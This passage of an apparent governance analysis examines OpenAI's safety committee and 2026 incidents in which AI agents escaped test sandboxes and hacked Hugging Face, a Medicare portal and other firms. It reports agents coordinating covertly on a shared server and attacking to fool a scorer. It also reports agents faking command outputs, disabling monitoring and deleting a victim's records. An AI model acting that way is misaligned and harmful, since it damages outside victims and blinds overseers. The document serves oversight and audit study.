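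In March 2024, shortly before the dismissal, OpenAI announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors. A hotline can protect someone who reports a single fact, but it would be less useful to someone who submits a long argument about security, because colleagues might recognise whose it is.

### The Safety and Security Committee

On 28 May 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced a new board committee to make recommendations on safety and security. The committee had 90 days to examine OpenAI's processes and report to the full board. Its members were four directors, including Altman, and five of the company's technical leaders, such as the head of security and the chief scientist. Six of the nine worked for the company they were to review. The retired general Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, joined in June.

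That September, the committee became an "independent Board oversight committee", according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Zico Kolter, who heads Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, became its chair. The other members named were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman and the five technical leaders were no longer listed.

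The committee, together with the full board, could now delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. It had already reviewed o1's test results and the criteria OpenAI used to decide that the model was fit for release. It would also receive regular reports on tests and on problems found after release, and would talk regularly with people from the safety and security teams.

Altman's departure from the committee removed an obvious conflict of interest, but the committee's information still came from executives. "Company leadership" would brief it on safety evaluations for "major model releases". If executives thought of a launch as a minor preview, as they had with ChatGPT, the committee might hear nothing beforehand. The promise of briefings also doesn't clearly cover a model that only OpenAI's staff use.

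In the same announcement, OpenAI said it was pursuing "expanded internal information segmentation", meaning tighter limits on what each employee could see. That is a reasonable response to a hacker who had read a company-wide forum, but it also makes any one employee who talks to the committee less likely to know enough to contradict a briefing.

### The conditions of the 2025 restructuring

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would keep control through its power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, agreed on certain conditions not to object.

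According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee stays with the nonprofit and can halt a release even when the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. So executives can't overcome its objection by showing that the company followed its safety framework. When the corporation's directors decide a safety or security question, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

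OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) also requires a contract between the nonprofit and the corporation that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. Kolter, as chair, can't sit on the corporation's board, but he may attend all its meetings and those of its committees. He must receive everything the directors regularly receive, and anything else they receive about safety and security.

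In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), a critic named Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. In their *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the Not For Private Gain campaigners, who had fought the plan, called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original proposal, but noted that the two boards had the same members with one exception. The conditions require only one more director, within a year, who sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. The campaigners also complained that OpenAI had not published the September 2024 document containing the committee's full mandate.

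### Who decides what the committee learns

The power to halt a release is useful only if the committee learns of a reason to use it. OpenAI's announcements and the agreement with California describe several ways the committee or its parent board might receive this information.

| Channel | Since | Who controls what comes through it |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous hotline | March 2024 | The employee who calls, and whoever receives the report |
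| Briefings on major releases | September 2024 | Company executives |
| Regular reports on tests and monitoring | September 2024 | The teams that write them and the managers who approve them |
| Regular contact with safety and security staff | September 2024 | Unclear; it depends on who chooses the staff and whether their managers attend |
| The chair's right to attend meetings and read board papers | October 2025 | Mostly executives, because they prepare much of what the directors see |
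| The nonprofit's access to the corporation's staff, research and models | October 2025 | The nonprofit's board, if the two sides disagree |

Kolter's right to information depends on what the corporation's directors receive. If an executive keeps a bad test result from them, Kolter has no right to it under this condition either. He would then be in roughly the same position as Toner was in 2022, though he has more expertise in machine learning.

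The access agreement could be much more valuable. The corporation must provide, free of charge, the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably requires for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The corporation can't end the agreement without the nonprofit's written consent. The committee could presumably use the agreement to question an engineer or test a model without waiting for a briefing. But most of the people who would decide for the nonprofit also sit on the corporation's board. The committee would also have to know what to ask for, and part-time directors may not have time to find out.

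Neither the September 2024 announcement nor the California agreement gives the committee its own staff or auditors. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain urged OpenAI to give the committee full-time staff and consulting experts, arguing that part-time directors couldn't effectively oversee a company with thousands of employees by themselves. OpenAI may have provided such support since then, or may already have provided it without announcing it. Under the published terms, though, the committee can demand information but relies mostly on what executives and their teams send it.

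California required the corporation to set up an Audit & Risk Committee made up entirely of independent directors, and Kolter could attend its meetings. A chief audit executive would normally report to such a committee, but the agreement doesn't mention an internal audit team. Without one, the committee would depend on executives and outside accountants, as WorldCom's audit committee largely did.

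The attorneys general depend on the company for information too. California's agreement states that its attorney general is "expressly and solely relying" on information that OpenAI supplied and said was accurate. He can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review certain major changes, such as a sale of control, and not to check a decision to release a model. His office can meet senior people from the corporation every quarter and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. The agreement doesn't require meetings with the Safety and Security Committee.

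Not For Private Gain called on the attorneys general to require that the committee's important safety decisions be recorded in writing when they were made. The campaigners wanted proof that the committee had considered only the mission. If the records also listed the documents the committee had received, an auditor could compare those documents with what the evaluation team knew that day.

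## OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face attack in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, without a person directing each one. OpenAI staff had seen related behaviour as early as May, but the company didn't work out that its own agents had carried out the attack until 20 July, a week after it ended.

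OpenAI gave its account in the *OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes what they learned during six days at the company. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both accounts rely on records that OpenAI collected.

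### What the agents did

OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to exploit a known software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the filters that block hacking in its products. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed environment without internet access. But the agents could all download software packages from the same internal server, which ran Artifactory.

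Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI says no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from that group. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. They found they could leave messages for each other on the package server, and that flaws in the server let them reach the internet, where they collected login details that people had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these details and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to run their own code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and to download four private code repositories.

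Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The investigators also searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human to the hacking. They found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone.

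The two accounts disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to find solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues say the agents had already worked out how to generate the right answers, but believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject improperly obtained answers. In their account, the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI had never switched on such a check. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the main motive.

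### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI's report describes several warnings but rarely names the team that received them.

| Date (2026) | Signal | Who had it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent used a message board, and agents reached the internet without permission | "An internal team" | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A security tool detected an agent scanning the internal network | On-call response staff | Traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
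| 5 July | The package server had crashed, and agents had gained administrator control of it | Incident responders | Took the server offline and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer | Asked whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | The security tool detected unusual activity linked to the package server | Incident responders | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
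| 20 July | The agents' files contained Hugging Face login details | Incident responders and Hugging Face | Compared evidence and identified OpenAI's agents as the likely attackers |

On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, the on-call staff knew that agents in a hacking test were using the package server both as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. OpenAI hasn't explained why the staff let the test continue. They may have assumed that any hacking test would set off security alarms.

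When the server failed a week later, responders found a much more serious problem. Yet according to OpenAI, the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time". Responders had identified the board on 27 June, so their own leaders had apparently not learned of it in eight days. Nothing in OpenAI's account indicates that anyone hid it. This resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA.

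### Why nobody put the signals together

OpenAI treated the July compromise as a fault in a server. Its staff removed a password that the agents had shared, blocked the vulnerable parts of the software and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. These repairs were sensible, but by 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board.

The repairs failed partly because the model had learned to improvise ways to communicate. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents could use the old board, and its later review found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for this improvisation. An engineer who knew about the server but not the training could reasonably have thought the repair was enough, even though the training history gave reason to expect that the agents would look for another route.

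The warnings also didn't belong clearly to either security or alignment. Security staff usually look for intruders, while alignment researchers study whether models do what people intend. In its plan for improvement, OpenAI says new kinds of agent behaviour don't always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident. It doesn't say whether a security team or an alignment team noticed the message board in May, or whether that team told the other.

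The agents discussed their plans openly in their chains of thought, the reasoning that models like these write out before they act, but nobody was watching it. OpenAI already had software to monitor this reasoning, but had mainly applied it to coding agents that its staff used, rather than to research and testing. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the company admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

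OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. How harshly to judge the on-call staff depends on how many alarms they were handling. Their advice on 27 June looks more reasonable if they had dismissed 200 harmless scans that month than if this alarm was one of only three. OpenAI hasn't published the number of alarms, but an internal auditor could get it from the alert log.

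An auditor with access to all the records could have noticed that the same server was involved in May, June and July. A register that listed incidents only by model might not have shown this, because the May signals came from training runs and the later ones came from tests. To show the connection, the register would also have to record which shared systems each incident touched.

### Whether OpenAI needed an outsider's notice

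Hugging Face discovered the attack itself and cut the agents off on 13 July. Much of the activity had already subsided because many agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that when Hugging Face announced the attack three days later, it had notified law enforcement but didn't know who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

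OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only to ask about its own data. By then, a public announcement had described an attack by an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI's files showed that its own agents had taken over an internal server less than two weeks before the announcement, but nobody seems to have connected the two events.

The alert on 19 July came from OpenAI's own security tool and concerned an attack that agents had begun on OpenAI's infrastructure, separate from the one on Hugging Face. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored with another outside company. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already cancelled two of those logins and had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

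OpenAI detected the misbehaviour without outside help, but needed Hugging Face's evidence to establish quickly what its agents had done. It would probably have contacted Hugging Face even without the announcement of 16 July, because the stolen logins had to be cancelled. But if the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no alert on 19 July, and OpenAI might have learned of its role from Hugging Face or the police.

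### How the outside investigators worked

OpenAI first invited the three investigators for two days at the end of July and gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators included in their draft reports their questions about how OpenAI had chosen the data and the gaps they saw in it. OpenAI invited them back twice in August and eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. In this case, openly stating what they had been unable to examine helped the investigators get more evidence.

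They also received about 1.2 million entries from the message board, many of them fragments of larger files, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. To check whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

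Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues warn that it made mistakes, often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and might have misled them without their noticing. Without it, though, three people could have read only a tiny part of the evidence in six days. The Decoder reports that METR has acknowledged a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

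OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and withheld some figures and some details of how it trained and used the research model. The investigators say nothing OpenAI removed was important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also admit that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging other labs from inviting outsiders in. They say these concerns affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their main conclusions.

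The larger limitation was the scope. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded both the warnings in May and the attack on its own systems on 19 July. The agreement also left out how well the safeguards worked, how training had produced the behaviour, how OpenAI had investigated the attack and whether its planned fixes were adequate. It didn't cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The alert of 27 June fell within the period, but the agreement didn't include assessing the staff's response to it. The outside report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but the public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of what its employees knew. OpenAI says that CrowdStrike, a security firm, checked its key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers.

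Even within their scope, the investigators couldn't fully trust the transcripts, because agents had faked the result of at least one command in about 7% of them. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but more skilful ones would have been harder to spot.

OpenAI, by contrast, says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the agents faked a command's output and the log accurately recorded that faked output. An auditor therefore can't treat a logged result as proof of which command ran.

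### Who assessed risk at OpenAI

OpenAI describes two bodies that oversee this kind of risk. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, assesses what frontier models can do and whether their safeguards are adequate, then makes recommendations to executives. The Safety and Security Committee oversees safety for the nonprofit's board and can halt a release. OpenAI says its investigation and repairs went through its usual safety governance, but it does not say when either body first heard about the message board. The committee's promised briefings cover "major model releases", but OpenAI never planned to release this research model.

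Accounts differ on how OpenAI organised the work below these bodies. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI dissolved its central Preparedness team, which shared its name with the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI denies dissolving the team and says the research leaders for each risk area report to its head of safety. Both accounts may describe the same reorganisation, since a company can keep a function while spreading its staff among several managers. Organisation charts from June and August, and a list of who had to sign each risk assessment, would show how much changed.

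A central team's main advantage is that it can compare evidence about different risks and apply the same standard to all of them. It can also disagree with a research leader because it doesn't work for that person. But it depends on other teams for information, as NASA's safety staff did, and may hear about a problem late. It can also delay every release if it has too few people.

Specialists within each research area are likely to notice problems sooner and understand them better, but they may also feel more pressure to approve their colleagues' work. Some risks also span more than one area. If five leaders each cover one risk, a problem can involve any of ten pairs of areas, and the head of safety may be the only person who sees all five. The July attack combined the agents' hacking skill, their tendency to cheat and a shared server with poor controls, so an assessment of any one of these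 alone might have missed the danger.

The incident is weak evidence for either centralising assessment or leaving it to specialists. The warnings in May and June came before the reported change, so the absence of a central team can't explain why nobody acted on them. A central team might also have missed them if its job was to test what models could do rather than to follow up security alerts. After the attack, OpenAI planned to centralise its incident response. That is compatible with leaving assessment to specialists, provided they all report warnings to the same place and someone there can stop a test.

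### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and soon afterwards subpoenaed OpenAI. On 16 November, he sued the nonprofit, OpenAI Foundation, and the business, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state accuses them of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. The state wants a court order, the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

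California alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Losing control of an agent doesn't necessarily mean that it attacked anyone, and IBTimes UK describes the 80 as cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Without a list of the cases and a definition of losing control, it is hard to tell how many were serious.

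NPR says the state accused OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. The press accounts don't name an employee or describe a specific warning that was suppressed. If the claim is true, it could help explain why staff who noticed the message board in May didn't do more about it, but OpenAI's timeline is equally consistent with staff speaking up and getting no response, or seeing nothing remarkable. To determine which happened, an investigator would need the messages staff sent at the time.

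The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls. Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's own report partly supports this, because responders knew after 27 June that agents were misusing the package server, which made further misuse foreseeable. It is less clear that anyone at the company could have predicted an attack of this size on another company.

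The state says OpenAI has also obstructed its inquiries. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the complaint, via the news site CyberScoop, as saying that the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. The attorney general had relied solely on information from OpenAI when the company restructured in 2025, and a year later his office complained that it could not get detailed answers even with a subpoena.

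OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to. In the remarks that NPR and the Associated Press quoted, he did not dispute the figure of 80 or respond to the claim about employees.

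### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and testing of frontier models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. The monitors check for signs of cheating, sabotage, data theft and attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes, and the most severe alerts page somebody at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a page is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

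This last rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue a test after an alarm. On 27 June, the on-call staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have needed proof that the alarm was false to continue, but the scan they found was real. Before the Challenger launch, NASA's managers shifted the burden of proof the other way, onto those who wanted to stop the launch.

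OpenAI says its new monitors would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company revised the monitors after studying this attack, so detecting it is an easy test. A page alone also wouldn't have been enough, since an alert did reach the on-call staff on 27 June.

False alarms could weaken the rule. If the monitors checked a million agent runs a week and wrongly marked one in 10,000 as severe, staff would be paged for 100 false alarms a week, or about 14 a day, and each could halt somebody's work. Researchers with a deadline would soon press for a higher threshold. An internal auditor should check who can change the threshold, how often they have done so, and what happened to a sample of the alerts that staff dismissed.

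Monitoring also needs to be protected from the agents. During the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, the agents obtained login details for the company's security monitoring tool. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to an Associated Press account of California's complaint.

Other changes were still plans when OpenAI published its report. OpenAI was developing tools to shut down a whole class of tests at once, and to end a test automatically if nobody answered a page. It also promised written rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part in the response, and who may pause a test or approve its restart. Those behaviours include unauthorised coordination between agents, so a team that saw a message board like the one in May would have to report it.

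The published plan has no rule for when executives must tell the Safety and Security Committee about an incident. Alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, which all report to management. If the board wants to hear about the next incident before another company announces it, it could require notice within a day whenever an agent leaves its sandbox or staff decide not to stop a test after a severe alert.

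## Intrusions by AI agents that labs discovered late

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. By then, models from Anthropic and Google had also broken into other companies' systems, apparently without either lab knowing. An OpenAI agent had also got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, a month earlier. Meta later confirmed a case of its own.

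All dates in the table are from 2026. The brackets give the time since the previous step, where the published dates allow it.

| Case | Intrusion | Developer learned of it | Victim heard | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August (up to 55 days) | 10 September (at least 29 days) | 24 September (14 days) |
| Anthropic, three incidents | April onwards | 24 July (about three months after the earliest) | 27 July for two victims (3 days); no date for the third | 30 July (3 days) |
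| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August (about seven months) | No date published | 9 September |
| Meta | No date published | Late July | No date published | By 6 August |
| Google | May | Late July (two to three months) | No date published | About 18 September |

### How the cases came to light

Apart from the Medicare breach, these intrusions all happened in tests built by Irregular, a Tel Aviv startup that labs hire to measure how well their models can hack. A model was supposed to break into a simulated company, but the test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, and some models attacked real companies.

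OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the transcripts of 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began the search on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. The earliest intrusions had gone undetected for about three months. The two victims Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything.

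The search missed an intrusion from January. Anthropic found it in August, partly because it was collecting transcripts for METR to review in an independent investigation and came across more runs with internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking, and had its own model, Claude, review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic says this turned up the same four incidents and no others as serious.

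Meta and Google learned of the problem from Irregular. A company representative said that "all relevant labs were notified in late July", according to Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests*. Anthropic had told Irregular on 27 July, so the contractor seems to have passed the news on within days.

The public heard of both cases through journalists. The Information reported that Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 had entered another company's systems and altered them. Meta then confirmed an intrusion and promised a "full retrospective", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*. Google said nothing publicly for about seven weeks. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* says Google confirmed the intrusions only after questions from The Wall Street Journal, though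 it had informed the three companies and federal authorities.

Google said it had stayed silent about the intrusions because they had done no damage and because they were comparable to a bug bounty. Companies that offer bug bounties invite researchers to look for security flaws and report them, but these three companies had invited nobody. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google didn't regard the behaviour as misalignment, because Gemini stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company.

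Three stops are weak evidence that Gemini would stop reliably. A model that stopped half the time would have a 12.5% chance of stopping in all three cases. One of Anthropic's models also stopped when it realised its target was real, but when Anthropic re-ran it from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack.

### Four weeks before an email to Medicare

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began reviewing its records of billions of training and test runs and found the Medicare breach. In one run, an internal agent without the usual safeguards had taken non-public data from Medicare's statistics portal while researching medical spending. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and Australian officials rated the impact as low.

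Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents that a minister released to parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had written up the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff saw the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Anyone else who found the flaw could therefore have used it for at least 34 days after OpenAI documented the breach.

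OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to deal with their technical counterparts.

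Within three days, Anthropic told the victims it could reach, and it published three days later. Its victims could therefore start securing their systems in July, although Anthropic had to correct its explanation in September. That correction shows some merit in waiting for the facts, but a victim mainly needs to know what an agent reached and how it got in, and can learn later why the agent did it.

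The Australian government was partly responsible for the two-week delay between the email and the public announcement. On 18 September, the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. The prime minister's office didn't hear of the breach until the next day.

Kwon said OpenAI now notifies victims even when it doesn't fully understand an incident, and that it reported a later intrusion to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) says the company is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. By October, it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents and was spending over $500,000 a day on AI models to help search about 50 petabytes of data.

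### What Irregular held and what the labs held

OpenAI ran the Medicare agent itself, so it had all the records of what the agent did. In the other cases, the lab and its contractor each held part of the evidence.

Irregular built the environment, so it controlled the network settings and chose the simulated company's name. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular admits that the invented name in one test matched a real web domain, which its background check had missed. Anthropic supplied the model, specified the prompt and had the transcripts, including the model's written reasoning. Anthropic says both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

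Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access, but Irregular's environment provided it. This contradiction was the most important evidence. An auditor who read only the prompt would have thought the model was isolated, and one who saw only the network settings might have thought the connection was intentional, since Irregular says some realistic tests need the internet. Anthropic attributes the contradiction to a misunderstanding between the companies. Irregular has promised a clearer process for agreeing on and documenting each test's setup, which suggests that the existing records weren't good enough to expose the problem.

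Irregular could also see that models from several of its customers had attacked the same real domain, whereas each lab normally saw only its own model's runs. The labs' lists of victims may therefore overlap.

The companies describe their responsibility differently. Meta attributed its case to a configuration error introduced by Irregular. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that OpenAI blamed an incident of its own on a "testing environment misconfiguration" by Irregular. According to ComplexDiscovery, OpenAI disclosed that incident on 4 August, and it was separate from the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic said that many factors had contributed, but that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

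Irregular acknowledges human error in choosing the company name and says it left internet access on unintentionally. It has also stressed that no model made a "sandbox escape", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). The distinction is fair, because using an open connection shows less skill than breaking out of a sealed environment, but it also makes the failure to check the connection look worse.

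Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, but Anthropic says its first three incidents involved three different scenarios. The two companies may be describing different things, since Irregular's account focuses on the test with the matching name. An auditor would want to establish how many scenarios were faulty, because Irregular could fix a single faulty scenario by withdrawing it, but if the fault was more general, someone would have to check every other test the company had built.

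Irregular also waited for the labs concerned to comment before publishing its account, out of respect for their own processes. That is understandable for a contractor that depends on its customers, but it let each lab's executives decide when the public would learn of the incidents. A lab's board could at least protect itself by requiring contractors to report such incidents to the chief audit executive as well as to the team that hired them.

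### Anthropic's account of the failure and its repairs

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says the company had relied largely on a single defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally had software review only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

This happened during a major security campaign. From early April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and it set its own computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. "What this work missed was evaluations", the company writes, "and third-party evaluations above all." The campaign had concentrated on Anthropic's own systems, but its models were also running on a contractor's systems.

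Anthropic paused its hacking tests after the incidents and has since resumed them with new controls. In its internal tests, software now looks for attempts to escape or unexpected internet access, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside testers of unreleased models with reduced safeguards to:

- keep tests off the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation
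- have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins
- confirm that each task has a solution, since models that get stuck look for other routes
- tell the model which systems it may and may not touch
- monitor each run, and stop it if the model goes outside those limits

Anthropic searched its recent internal tests and found no model that had broken out of the sandbox to reach outside systems, but it did find various configuration faults that models had used. So there were probably faults for an internal auditor to find at Anthropic as well as at Irregular.

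Anthropic also changed its explanation of the models' behaviour. In July, it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September, it admitted it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now thinks the models tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and were too willing to cause harm to finish a task. In September, it also reported that one model had deleted records at a victim company, which it had not mentioned in July.

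One kind of Anthropic monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would have missed the most worrying incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. An auditor should therefore compare a model's account of where it is running with the network records. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in that incident when they were tested.

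### Whether a routine audit would have found the fault

Auditors who read a random sample of transcripts would probably have missed the intrusions. In Anthropic's first search, six of the 141,006 runs had led to the three intrusions. If auditors had read a random 1% of the runs, they would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six (1 − 0.99^6). For an even chance, they would have needed to read about 11%, or more than 15,000 transcripts. Recognising an intrusion would also have been hard. Irregular says the models usually went astray late in a run, after hundreds of steps, and the logs were full of the simulated attacks that the test called for.

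Testing the connection would have been much easier. An auditor could have asked an engineer to open an ordinary website from inside the environment, which would have revealed an open connection within minutes, whether or not any model had used it. If one environment in ten had the fault (an invented figure), testing 20 at random would have had an 88% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9^20).

The January intrusion shows that at least one environment was open by then, so an audit in February or March could have found the fault before the intrusions of April and May. But Irregular typically completes its evaluations in two or three days and varies their settings, so an environment that passed in March might fail in April. The auditors would therefore have had to check that somebody tested the connection before every evaluation, look at the records of those tests and repeat a few themselves.

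Three other checks would have been useful. Auditors could have checked shortly before a test whether each invented company name matched a real web domain, since people register new domains all the time. They could have asked for proof that each task had a solution. And they could have made a harmless attempt to contact an outside website during a test, to see whether anyone at the lab or the contractor noticed.

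It is less clear that an audit team would have planned any of this. Anthropic concedes that an environment containing only fictional companies "may appear to be low-risk", so a plan based on risk ratings could easily have left it out. The lab's contract would also have had to give the auditors the right to test Irregular's systems.

None of these connection tests would have prevented the Medicare breach, because that agent was supposed to use the internet. They would not have prevented an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August either. The institute had deliberately given an Anthropic model internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions. In such cases, an auditor has to ask who is watching what the agent does. Auditors examining OpenAI that spring could have told the board that the company's monitoring mostly left out research and testing,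 though they could not have predicted which website an agent would attack.

Auditors could also have shortened the delay after OpenAI discovered the breach. They could compare the date of each intrusion in the security team's records with the date the company told the victim. In early September, that check would have shown that OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August but had not notified the Australian government.

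## Anthropic's internal and external reviews of its risk reports

On 14 August 2026, two weeks after disclosing that its models had broken into other companies' systems, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which act against their developer's intentions. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the estimate went from "very low" to "low". Anthropic published the new estimate in a risk report, an assessment of catastrophic risk that its policy requires every three to six months. The policy doesn't mention an internal audit team, so colleagues, outsiders, directors and trustees are responsible for checking these reports.

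### From first draft to the board

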